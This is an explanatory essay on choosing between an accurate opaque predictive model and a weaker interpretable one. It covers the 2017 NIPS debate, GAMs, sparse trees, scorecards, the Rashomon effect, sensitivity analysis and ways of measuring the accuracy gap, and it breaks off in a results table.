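# Choosing between an accurate opaque model and a weaker interpretable one, and what sensitivity analysis adds

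## The choice and the debate over it

Anyone putting a predictive model into use may have to choose between a more accurate model that nobody can understand by reading it and a less accurate one that a person can follow from the facts of a case to its answer. Lenders, hospitals and courts can face this choice because they use models to estimate risks about individual people. Statisticians and machine learning researchers have argued for more than twenty years about which kind of model to prefer. They have also argued about whether good enough checks on a model's behaviour make it less important to understand the model.

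### Basic terms

A predictive model is a rule, in practice software, that uses known facts about a case (its inputs) to estimate something unknown (its output). A lender's model might take an applicant's debt ratio, number of late payments and average account age, and estimate the probability that the applicant will repay.

In machine learning, the developer collects past cases with known outcomes, called the training data, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit those outcomes closely. The developer holds back other cases, called the test data, to check how well the model predicts their outcomes. "Accuracy", in the loose sense common in this debate, means the model's score on the test data.

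Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that developers usually split one pool of cases at random into training and test data. That score therefore shows only how the model does on more cases of the same kind. Conditions in use may differ, and sometimes the model changes them. For example, people who learn what raises a credit score can ask for a higher credit limit, which improves their debt ratio without making them more likely to repay. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the data in use a distribution shift.

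An interpretable model is one whose own workings a person can read and follow. The standard example is a short decision tree, which reaches its prediction through a few yes-or-no questions. In a commercial example, the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models by logistic regression, which gives each input a weight and adds the weighted inputs into a score. Lipton notes that FICO cites interpretability as a reason for using this method.

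An opaque model, or "black box", is too complex or too secret for a person to follow from input to output. A deep neural network is opaque because it passes its inputs through many layers of small calculations. A simple formula that a vendor refuses to disclose is opaque to everyone outside the company. The accuracy gap is the difference in predictive performance between the best opaque model and the best interpretable one, on the data and the measure that matter for the use.

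Someone who chooses the opaque model can still study it. One way is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for an output after the model has produced it, for example by telling an applicant that the loan was refused for lack of collateral. The explanation may not match what the model did. Another way is sensitivity analysis, the systematic study of how the output changes as the inputs vary. An analyst might raise the applicant's debt ratio by five points, hold everything else fixed and record how far the estimate moves, then do the same for other inputs and for combinations of them. The analyst needs to be able to run the model but not to see inside it, so sensitivity analysis works on both opaque and interpretable models.

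### Where the supposed trade-off comes from

*Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman, is the best-known statement of the conflict. Breiman divided his profession into people who assume a formula for how nature produced the data, and people who treat that process as unknown and judge a model by its predictions. He favored the second group. He argued that the most accurate predictions generally require more complex methods than simple, readable functions. He called this the "Occam dilemma", after Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations. He contrasted the decision tree, which is easy to read but predicts only fairly well, with the random forest, a method of his own in which many trees vote. The forest predicts much better, but nobody can realistically trace its vote. Breiman advised going for accuracy first and trying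 to understand the model afterwards.

Breiman was generalising from the methods and datasets he knew. He did not prove that a readable model must be less accurate on every problem, so a developer with two candidates still has to measure the gap. By 2017, however, even Rich Caruana, a Microsoft researcher and leading advocate of readable models, largely accepted the pattern. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, he told a scientific meeting that the most accurate methods are often the least intelligible (Caruana, 2017). He repeated the point in a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, where he classed deep networks, boosted trees and random forests as accurate, and logistic regression, small trees and short lists of rules as intelligible.

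Caruana agreed with Breiman that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but he drew a different lesson from it. He said that using the most accurate models in healthcare can be dangerous because nobody can yet understand them. On this view, the trade-off limits how accurate a model can be and still be safe to deploy, since the people responsible for it need to understand, validate and edit it.

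### Several meanings of "interpretable"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word itself. Lipton reviewed the research and found that papers regularly claimed interpretability for a model without defining it, and that the definitions on offer did not match. He separates transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else the model can tell its users. Transparency in turn can apply at different levels:

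- the whole model, if a person can take the inputs and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time ("simulatability");
- its parts, if each input, weight and step has a meaning that a person can put into words ("decomposability"); and
- the training procedure, if there is proof that it will settle on a single solution ("algorithmic transparency").

A model can be easy to read in its parts but hard to understand as a whole. Anyone can read a single step of a decision tree with thousands of branches, but nobody can keep the whole tree in mind, and a compact neural network may be easier to work through. Lipton concludes that neither linear models nor decision trees are inherently interpretable. Readable parts can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy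 or weak immunity. A reader who took a positive weight at face value could conclude that the vaccine causes flu. The type of model is therefore a poor guide to whether people can understand it, and someone who knows the field has to try to follow the specific model being considered.

Lipton also asks why people want interpretability at all. An ordinary test needs only predictions and true outcomes, so the demand for something more suggests that the score leaves out something people care about. He finds several such concerns in the literature: trust, clues about causes, performance in new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness. Trust is ambiguous. If it means confidence that the model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model justifies it and interpretability adds nothing. But a test score may not be enough to justify confidence that the model will serve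 the real goal under real conditions.

He made the argument again in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), a paper for the symposium that also hosted the debate. He complained that researchers had produced technical solutions before settling the technical questions, and had failed to ask what the interpretability was for. He added that people blamed the opacity of neural networks for some problems shared by all models trained on past outcomes.

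### The debate of December 2017

The symposium took place in Long Beach, California, on 7 December 2017, as part of NIPS, the annual machine learning conference now known as NeurIPS. One attendee put the audience at more than 3,000. The organisers leaned towards interpretability in their abstract, *Interpretable Machine Learning*. They wrote that plain black-box models would not be enough for self-driving cars, because engineers need to understand the rare but serious mistakes. They also promised a moderated debate, with arguments on each side and follow-up questions. A speaker at the symposium, writing in the Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), gave the debate question as "do we even need interpretability?" and found its treatment "somewhat sloppy but entertaining".

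The NIPS programme entry, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), lists three debaters without their positions. LeCun was then director of AI research at Facebook and a professor at New York University. The symposium's proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), list Simard and Caruana among the five organisers. One critic of the event counted four speakers on the panel. A recording exists, but the written record is limited to a summary posted on Twitter, a statistician's blog post reacting to it, and readers' comments. These show that LeCun argued that interpretability is not necessary and that Caruana answered him, but they do not show which side Simard took.

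According to a commenter who went back to what LeCun had said, his main point was that testing is what matters in the end. He compared models with medicines. Drug trials run in stages, starting with animals, and the organisers stop a trial if too many patients die or if the drug clearly works. He added that doctors used aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. The statistician had attacked him based on the Twitter summary, which made him sound more careless about patients than this. LeCun has since repeated the position. Nabla's *AI in Healthcare*, a blog post from a company that sells AI to clinicians, quotes him as saying that "testing and clinical trials is really where the answer is... more than explainability".

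The argument fits LeCun's response to another talk at the same conference. Ali Rahimi, a researcher accepting an award there, had compared machine learning to alchemy because its practitioners use methods they cannot explain. LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that understanding is good, but that in the history of technology the working device has almost always come before the theory.

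According to the commenter, Caruana answered that people can find faults in the testing only if they can interpret the results. He cited a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. LeCun conceded only that testing requires care.

Caruana's objection is serious because a test set usually comes from the same records as the training data. A model that relies on a pattern found only in those records scores better on both, so this flaw can help it pass the test. LeCun's comparison with medicine does not fully answer the objection. A clinical trial gives the treatment to new patients and observes the results, and few predictive models go through anything like it before use. If LeCun means trials of that kind, he is asking for much more than a good score on held-back data, and Caruana's objection is weaker, though it still applies in full to a developer who has only the test score.

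The statistician who had criticised LeCun thought the need for interpretability depended on how hard new data are to get. Where data are practically unlimited, as in the game of Go, he saw no reason to want interpretability, since one can keep testing. Where each new case takes a scientific or human toll, he thought that people who cannot interpret a model have no chance of sense-checking its predictions. That goes too far, because people can also sense-check predictions by varying the inputs. Still, the difficulty of testing seems to explain much of the disagreement between the two sides.

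In *My NIPS write up*, a data scientist who attended connected the debate to the older division that Breiman had described. He suggested that the panel had overlooked that a field makes its own later progress harder when it settles for good results without understanding them.

### Norvig's case for checking outputs

A few months earlier Peter Norvig, then research director at Google, had made a related argument at an event in Sydney, reported in TechCentral.ie's *Google's research chief questions value of explainable AI* (2017). Psychologists have found, he said, that a person who has to explain a decision often makes the decision first and constructs the explanation afterwards, and the explanation may not be the true one. He said machine learning could end up working the same way, with one system that produces the answer and a second that learns to explain it.

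He then gave the example of a rejected loan. The lender, human or machine, tells the applicant that the collateral was too small. The applicant cannot tell from this explanation whether that was the real reason or whether the lender reacted to the applicant's skin colour. Someone who looks at all of the lender's decisions over a wide variety of cases can find a bias that no single decision reveals. If the lender is a machine, they can also change the input slightly and see whether the output changes.

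This is the idea behind sensitivity analysis, though Norvig did not use the term or set out a method. His claim was also weaker than the headline suggests, since he thought it was good to have both the explanation and a level of checks.

His examples count against post-hoc explanations, whether from people or from a second system, but not against a model that a person can read directly. If a lender decides by a short published formula, the applicant can see whether the formula includes collateral and how much weight it gives it. But an input such as a postcode may stand in for race, and the formula alone will not reveal that, so Norvig's check over many decisions remains useful. The machine learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho made the same distinction about language models in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023). He wrote that interpretability is about knowing the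 mechanism behind a prediction, and that a language model's explanation of itself is not guaranteed to be strongly tied to that mechanism.

### Three claims in dispute

The exchanges of 2017 leave three claims for anyone with two candidate models to test.

One view is that the more accurate model should be used. LeCun came closest to this view when he preferred good prediction to good interpretability. The argument for it is that wrong predictions harm people, and an institution that knowingly picks the weaker model accepts more errors for a benefit it may find hard to name. This argument depends on whether the accuracy gap is real and whether the test score measures what will matter in use, both of which the developer can check.

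Another view is that varying a model's inputs matters more than reading the model. Norvig gave a weaker form of the argument. An experiment shows what the model does, whatever anyone believes about its workings, and doesn't require simplifying it. But someone has to decide which inputs to vary and what the right response would be, and a person who has read the model may know better where to look.

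The last view is that interpretability is mainly a debugging aid, which developers can do without once they have found and fixed a system's faults. Caruana's defence of interpretability at Long Beach lends this some support, since he pointed to a fault that it had exposed. The Future of Life Institute report includes the similar point that understanding AI systems would be less important if they never made mistakes. Cho regards interpretability as extremely useful but perhaps not necessary for building and deploying systems. In the same 2023 collection, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls it essential for judging whether a system is robust and trustworthy.

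The disagreement has continued. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretation can do more than trace unwanted behaviour to its cause. They also want it to detect cases in which a faulty mechanism invalidates the output, and to predict failures before they happen. Interpretability methods must first, they argue, produce claims that others can reproduce and could prove false. Some of the purposes on Lipton's list fall outside debugging. For example, an applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know the reasons for it even if the model has no fault.

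## Building the strongest interpretable candidate

The accuracy gap depends on both models, so a developer who puts little work into the interpretable one will overestimate the gap. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) questioned whether it is fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree method with a 2018 deep network. Rudin added that researchers were trained in deep learning but rarely in interpretable methods, and that the usual software toolkits offered little support for interpretable methods.

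In *InterpretML*, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released a free package for building interpretable models. They chose its default settings for speed, but recommended much heavier settings for the best accuracy, including 5,000 rounds of training. It is therefore unfair to compare a model built by running the defaults once with a neural network that a developer has spent a month tuning.

A 2021 survey by Rudin and five colleagues, also titled *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describes the general task as finding the model that minimises the sum of its prediction error and a penalty for whatever makes it hard to read, within any fixed limits the field requires. The survey's rule of thumb for tabular data, in which each column is a meaningful fact such as age, is to use additive models for large sets of continuous measurements, trees for categories that interact in complicated ways, and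 scorecards when people have to memorise the model.

### Generalized additive models

A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up one curve per input. Modern versions also include a few terms that depend on two inputs together:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, b₀ is a constant, fᵢ is the curve for input xᵢ, and fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of inputs. The link function g puts the expected outcome on a scale where the terms can be added. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, g is usually the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), so that any total corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1.

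Logistic regression has the same form, but with a straight line for every input. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses age to show how much this restricts the model. The risk that a released prisoner reoffends should fall with age and then level off, and a straight line cannot represent that shape.

The InterpretML package includes a kind of GAM called the explainable boosting machine. Caruana, who defended interpretability in the 2017 debate, is one of its makers. The method builds each curve from many shallow decision trees, in steps that *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) sets out:

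1. The algorithm grows a shallow tree that may use only the first input, and adds a small fraction of its output to that input's curve.
2. It works out the residuals, which are the errors that remain, and fits a tree on the second input to them.
3. It continues through all the inputs, returns to the first and repeats the cycle many times.
4. Because each tree uses one input, the algorithm can merge all the trees for that input into one lookup table. A plot of the table is the curve.

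Ordinary boosting picks the most useful input at every step, so it can attribute a weaker input's effect to a stronger one that is correlated with it. The fixed rotation uses every input in turn. Nori and colleagues keep each step very small so that the order of the inputs does not matter.

The algorithm then looks for pairs of inputs to include. With 20 inputs there are 190 pairs, too many for anyone to read, so a procedure called FAST keeps the single-input curves, estimates how much each pair would reduce the remaining error, and ranks the pairs. According to *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023), the software kept the top ten by default. A reader can view each chosen pair as a heat map.

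According to the same work, an explainable boosting machine keeps a curve for every input, useful or not, and is no longer easy to understand once it has hundreds or thousands of terms. The developer may have to remove inputs before fitting it.

### Optimal sparse trees

Each end point of a decision tree, called a leaf, holds a prediction. A sparse tree has few leaves. The developer can state the aim as a single quantity to minimise:

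(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of leaves)

λ is the penalty for each leaf. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

CART, the classic method that Breiman and colleagues published in 1984, works greedily instead of minimising this quantity. It picks the question that best divides the data at each step, repeats this within each resulting group, and prunes some branches at the end. It never revises an early question that turned out badly.

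Exact methods search the whole set of possible trees without building every one. The program keeps the best tree found so far and, for each partly built tree, calculates the best score that any completed version could reach. If that score is no better than the current best, the program discards all the completions. When nothing is left to check, it has proved that no tree scores better on the training data, though another tree may do better on new cases.

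*Interpretable Machine Learning* gives an example from Monk 2, a small standard dataset. CART built a tree with 16 leaves that misclassified 24% of the training cases. An exact method called GOSDT found a tree with 9 leaves that misclassified 19%, and it also did better on the test data. If the score is the training error plus a penalty λ of 0.01 per leaf, the CART tree scores about 0.40 and the GOSDT tree about 0.28, where lower is better.

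Exact search also makes a poor result easier to interpret. If the best tree of a given size predicts badly, the developer knows to try a larger tree or another kind of model. If a CART tree predicts badly, the search may have missed a better tree of the same size.

The difficulty is computing time, which can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. In the 2021 survey, the practical limit was thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no inputs, solved in about ten minutes. By 2025, Rudin reported that accurate sparse trees could be found in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. Continuous inputs are still difficult because many of these methods need them converted to yes-or-no questions, such as "over 50?". Including every possible threshold makes the search much larger, but leaving some out may exclude the best tree.

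### Scorecards

A scorecard gives whole-number points for a few facts, and the user adds them up. *Interpretable Machine Learning* reproduces one that screens patients for obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep:

| Fact about the patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 2 |
| Body mass index of 40 or more | 2 more |
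| Female | −6 |

A total above 1 is a positive result. A 63-year-old woman with hypertension and a body mass index of 32 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4, so the doctor would refer her for a diagnostic test. Anyone can work out in their head that without hypertension she would score 0 and screen negative.

Some scorecards also convert the total into a probability. Rudin shows one that predicts arrest within three years of release, in which a total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50.0% and 2 means 73.1%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

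Rounding the weights of a fitted logistic regression is the obvious way to build a scorecard, but it can ruin the predictions. If the weights are 5.3, 6.1 and a long series of values around 0.3 or lower, rounding leaves 5, 6 and zeros. The scorecard then loses all the small weights, which together may have mattered a great deal.

A better method searches directly among whole-number weights, for example from −10 to 10, and adds a penalty for each input used. RiskSLIM, a program by Rudin and her colleague Berk Ustun, does this. Hospitals use a scorecard built with it in intensive care. In 2021 such programs could handle thousands of cases and tens of inputs within an hour.

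### Why an accurate simple model often exists

Building an interpretable model carefully is worthwhile only if some simple model can predict well. The main reason to expect one is Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the Rashomon set formally:

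R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

F is the class of models under consideration, such as all trees up to a certain depth. L(f) is the share of training cases that model f gets wrong, f* is the best model in F, and θ is how much higher than L(f*) a model's error can be for it to belong to the Rashomon set. If f* gets 20% of cases wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in F that gets at most 21% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to the set.

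The ratio tends to be larger when the outcome is noisy, meaning the inputs do not fully determine it. Whether someone commits another crime may depend on whether they find a job, which nobody can know on the day of release. Semenova and colleagues explain this effect in four steps.

First, noise makes a model's errors more variable. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases and chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes, the model will be wrong on 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of cases. A yes-or-no error with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the variance rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.

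Second, greater variance makes the training score a worse predictor of performance on new cases. Third, an analyst who sees the score drop on held-back data moves to a simpler class of models. The researchers simulated this choice on four real datasets, and the best tree depth fell as they added noise. Fourth, good models make up a larger share of a simpler class. As trees get deeper, the number of poor trees grows exponentially faster than the number of good ones. The researchers observed this larger share on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

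Rudin, summarising earlier work with Semenova, also explains why a large set tends to contain simple members. Suppose the set is large enough to include a good complex model and all the models close to it. If simpler models can approximate complex ones well, at least one of those nearby models is simple, and it is therefore nearly as accurate. For example, the functions close to a wiggly curve include smoother ones.

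This argument gives a developer good reason to look for a simple model, but does not guarantee that one exists for a particular dataset. The third step assumes that the simpler class did at least as well on held-back data, which the developer has to check. The developer also still needs the search methods above, because the argument does not include a way to find the model.

### Rudin's reply to Breiman

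In a 2025 paper, Rudin uses this theory to argue that Breiman's Occam dilemma and the Rashomon effect do not generally occur together, because a large set of good models is likely to include simple ones. Her argument requires an outcome noisy enough to produce many good models and a simpler class that can represent the complex models well enough.

She thinks Breiman saw a conflict because the only simple models he had in mind were linear models and CART trees. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, but the B was for CART, and he had no computer that could find the best tree.

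Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), told Breiman that all his models with between 27 and 36 inputs performed equally well on test data. His large scorecard also slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that Hoadley's case was an exception. Rudin says such results are the norm for noisy data, and cites her work on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, where complex methods did no better than logistic regression.

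The argument does not apply to problems where the inputs determine the answer. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so the outcome has little noise. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language. In her 2018 paper she described image networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, such as the head of a certain bird, and reported roughly the same accuracy as for ordinary networks. A person can see which comparisons decided the answer but cannot follow how the network calculates the similarity, so these networks are less interpretable than a scorecard.

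Interpretable models have limits on tabular data too. Rudin and her colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that making a model extremely small nearly always reduces its accuracy to some extent. Noise also depends on which inputs are available. An outcome that looks random given ten facts about a patient may be much more predictable from a scan. Rudin's statement that the trade-off "does not exist in the presence of noisy outcomes" is therefore broader than her own conditions support.

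### Recent ways to improve additive models

FAST considers only pairs of features and adds them greedily, so it can miss useful combinations. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead use an opaque model to choose which combinations to include in the interpretable one. The opaque model is a tabular foundation model, a large neural network trained in advance on many tables that can then make predictions for a new one. They use TabPFN, which was trained on synthetic tables.

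TabDistill first gives the dataset to TabPFN. For each case, a second program hides different combinations of inputs, records how the prediction changes, and lists the combinations that matter. TabDistill then passes the few combinations listed most often across all cases to an explainable boosting machine. The developer never deploys TabPFN. If one of the combinations is useless, the developer should be able to tell from the final model's test score.

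Models built with TabDistill ranked better on average than those built with FAST in tests using one to eight interactions on 79 datasets. All the datasets had fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than 10 inputs, so the benefit for larger problems is unproven. TabDistill can also choose combinations of three inputs, but these no longer fit on a single heat map. TabPFN itself still ranked first on regression tasks, which suggests that some gap can remain even against a carefully built additive model.

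Other work tries to make the pair terms easier to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the heat maps from current methods are often too irregular for people to check against what they know. He restricts every pair term to a single smooth hill or valley. In his Titanic example, three such terms and a constant add up to −1.919 for one passenger, which corresponds to a survival probability of about 13%. The restricted models were about as accurate as ordinary GAMs and, on some datasets, nearly as accurate as GAMs with free-form pair terms.

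### What the interpretable candidate costs

Interpretable models can take longer to train. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that fitting one input at a time makes their method somewhat slower than similar ones, and *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the training as computationally intensive. Koike had to run his training ten times from different starting points and keep the best result. Most of this extra computation happens before deployment. A finished GAM only looks up numbers and adds them, so it predicts very quickly.

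Expert time may cost more. Someone who knows the field has to decide what counts as readable, choose the inputs and judge whether the result makes sense. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) notes that an explainable boosting machine can be accurate and transparent yet contain effects that an expert cannot justify. Rudin accepts that many organisations have no analysts with the right training, but considers the expense worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, where a flawed model costs more than the analyst's time.

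In the New York project, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came after power engineers read the simple models and helped the team correct the data. A developer who compares the interpretable candidate with the opaque model before this stage may therefore underestimate the interpretable one.

### Curves that mislead when inputs are correlated

Reading each curve in a GAM as the effect of one input can mislead when inputs move together, a problem statisticians call concurvity. In the extreme case, two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal. The model "x₁", which ignores x₂, then gives exactly the same predictions as "3x₁ minus 2x₂", in which x₂ appears to lower the outcome. No test score can distinguish the two models while the inputs remain equal.

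*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) tested GAMs that fit each curve with a small neural network, using artificial data in which only the first of two inputs affected the outcome. When the inputs were identical, the ordinary model used both. A penalty for correlation between the curves pushed the model towards using just one. Which one it used was arbitrary when the inputs were identical, but when their correlation was 0.9, it was more likely to use the first. A moderate penalty reduced accuracy only slightly.

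The penalty does not fully solve the problem. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, found that it can leave curves that still depend on each other non-linearly. In another test, they replaced an input that directly affected the outcome with one that affected it only indirectly. The average error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, so a developer looking at accuracy could easily have accepted either model.

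This matters most when people use the curves to check for discrimination. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, fitted several GAMs to records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. One showed no effect of race on the predicted risk of reoffending, while another with similar accuracy showed a strong effect. The first used a training method that favours a few strong inputs, so other inputs correlated with race could hide any effect it had.

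Chang and colleagues also found that this method did worse on some small groups. On census data, its loss (a measure of error in the predicted probabilities) was 5% higher overall than the standard explainable boosting machine's, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race the census recorded as "Other". The shortest model may therefore not be the most transparent one.

Zhang and colleagues recommend giving experts several good models instead of one. If the curve for race is flat in one model and steep in another, the data have not settled whether race plays a part, and the flat curve is not evidence that it doesn't.

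## Measuring the accuracy gap

Once the developer has built the best interpretable candidate, the next step is to measure how much less accurate it is than the opaque model. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a linear model or a small tree, moving on to an additive model, and only then trying something more complex. Measuring performance each time shows how much each increase in complexity improves the predictions.

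Both models have to predict the same held-back cases. Otherwise, one may score better only because its patients were easier to predict. The developer should also choose each model's settings on separate data and use the test cases once, at the end. If someone tries twenty versions of a neural network on the test cases and reports the best score, that score partly reflects luck.

### Choosing what to measure

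Many published comparisons use the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random true case above a random non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC covers every possible cut-off, but a hospital will use only one. If its nurses have time to check 400 patients, the hospital needs to know each model's recall, the share of true cases it catches, at 400 alerts. If the models raise different numbers of alerts, one can catch more cases just by flagging more patients.

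Other decisions depend on the probability itself. A lender that sets interest rates by the risk of default needs a calibrated model, in which about 20% of the applicants given a 20% risk go on to default. Poor calibration may come from the training settings rather than the type of model. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models that estimate from survey answers whether a person has ever had a heart attack. Most of the models gave extra weight to the rare positive cases during training, and their probabilities were wrong by 23 to 29 percentage points on average. Two models that did not use the weighting were off by about one point.

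When the team retrained two of the weighted models without the extra weight, the error fell below half a point. A standard correction, fitted on separate data, reduced the error to half a point or less in all ten models without changing how well they ranked people. A developer should therefore correct both candidate models before comparing their probabilities.

Net benefit puts catches and false alarms on one scale:

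net benefit = (true alerts / N) − (false alerts / N) × p / (1 − p)

N is the number of patients, and p is the risk at which the hospital considers an alert just worth raising. If p is 10%, the hospital will accept nine false alarms to catch one patient, so each false alarm offsets one ninth of the benefit of catching a patient.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a hospital tests both models on 2,000 patients, 200 of whom deteriorate. Each model raises 400 alerts. The opaque model catches 170 of the 200 (85% recall), and the interpretable one catches 164 (82%).

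| | Interpretable model catches | Interpretable model misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model catches | 154 | 16 | 170 |
| Opaque model misses | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

The 154 patients whom both models catch and the 20 whom both miss do not help to tell the models apart. The gap depends on the other 26. Writing b for the 16 whom only the opaque model catches, c for the 10 whom only the interpretable model catches, and n for all 200:

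gap = (b − c) / n = 6 / 200 = 0.03

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √25.82 / 200 ≈ 0.025

95% interval = 0.03 ± 1.96 × 0.025, or about −0.02 to +0.08

The opaque model's recall is 3 points higher, but the data are also compatible with anything from a 2-point disadvantage to an 8-point advantage. If the two models were equally good, each of the 26 patients on whom they disagreed would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 10 would occur about a third of the time. Ignoring the pairing and treating the two recalls as results from separate groups of patients would give a wider interval, from about −4 to +10 points.

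The opaque model raises 230 of its 400 alerts for patients who do not deteriorate, and the interpretable model raises 236. If nine false alarms cancel out one catch, the opaque model is ahead by six to seven catches per 2,000 patients.

Although the interval includes zero, the hospital cannot conclude that the models are equally good. An advantage of 8 points would mean catching 16 more of the 200 patients. The hospital should decide before the test how large a loss it could accept, and check whether the interval rules out a larger one. If it could accept 2 points, this test is inconclusive. The hospital would need about 550 deteriorating patients, or 5,500 patients in all, to distinguish a 3-point gap from zero, assuming the same pattern of disagreement.

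Bin Tareaf and colleagues followed this procedure. Before testing, they set 0.005 as the largest loss in AUC they would accept. They also repeated the comparison on five random divisions of the data, because the interval from a single test set does not show how much the models would change if trained on other cases. Each model's AUC typically varied by about 0.002 between divisions, which is more than the difference between most of the models.

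### How a test score can overstate accuracy in use

Leakage is a common cause of misleading scores. It occurs when the inputs contain information that would not be available when someone needs the prediction. The heart data that Bin Tareaf and colleagues used come from a telephone survey run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had 442,067 usable respondents in 2022. Studies of these data often report an AUC near 0.89, but two of the 39 inputs, an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, may result from a heart attack.

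With those two inputs, all ten models had an AUC between 0.890 and 0.894. Without them, the range was 0.839 to 0.844. The leak therefore raised AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models. In this case it inflated every score by nearly the same amount and left the gap unchanged. But if a flexible model can exploit a leak that a simple model cannot represent, part of the measured gap will disappear in use.

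Test data may also be unrepresentative, and even when it is representative, the average result can hide a group that the model serves badly. The team's explainable boosting machine, the additive model described in the previous section, caught 89% of men's past heart attacks but 75% of women's at a cut-off chosen to catch 85% overall. An opaque boosted-tree model had almost the same difference between the sexes, so the lower recall for women does not favour either candidate here, but a developer would have to break the results down by group to know that.

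The third reason is distribution shift. To test for it, the team kept the models and their cut-offs unchanged and applied them to 430,755 people surveyed in 2023. The AUC changed by no more than 0.002, which is good evidence that the models carry over to the next year of the same survey. Applying them in another country, or in a clinic instead of a survey, would be a harder test.

In a well-known failure of this kind, hospitals used a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American company that sells patient-record software, supplied the model. It was a form of logistic regression, but Epic kept it secret, so it was opaque to hospitals. Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They found an AUC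 of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the cut-off they examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

Epic revised the model in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, the company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 figures therefore apply only to the first version.

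Later work also suggested that the model scored well partly because it picked up signs that doctors were already worried. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) counted only the predictions made before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, and the AUC fell to about 0.5.

The AUC in Wong's figures was 0.13 to 0.20 lower than in Epic's. Few published gaps between interpretable and opaque models are that large, so a developer may learn more from testing both models on local patients than from refining the comparison on old data.

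### Tables where the gap is small

Several large comparisons have found little or no gap on tabular data. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven types of GAM against seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets. After extensive tuning over 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off. Their result is a good reason not to assume that the interpretable candidate will be less accurate, though some datasets may still show a gap.

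*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviews 143 papers that compared the two kinds of model on 430 datasets in total. Neither was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more inputs, although this advantage narrowed over time. Such a review covers many real applications, but its results depend on how well the original researchers tuned each model.

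The heart survey allows a more direct comparison, because one team tuned and tested everything under the same rules. It included two tabular foundation models, the large pre-trained networks introduced in the previous section. The results without the two leaking inputs were:

| Model | Type | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | interpretable | 0.8405 |
| Explainable boosting machine | interpretable | 0.8430 |
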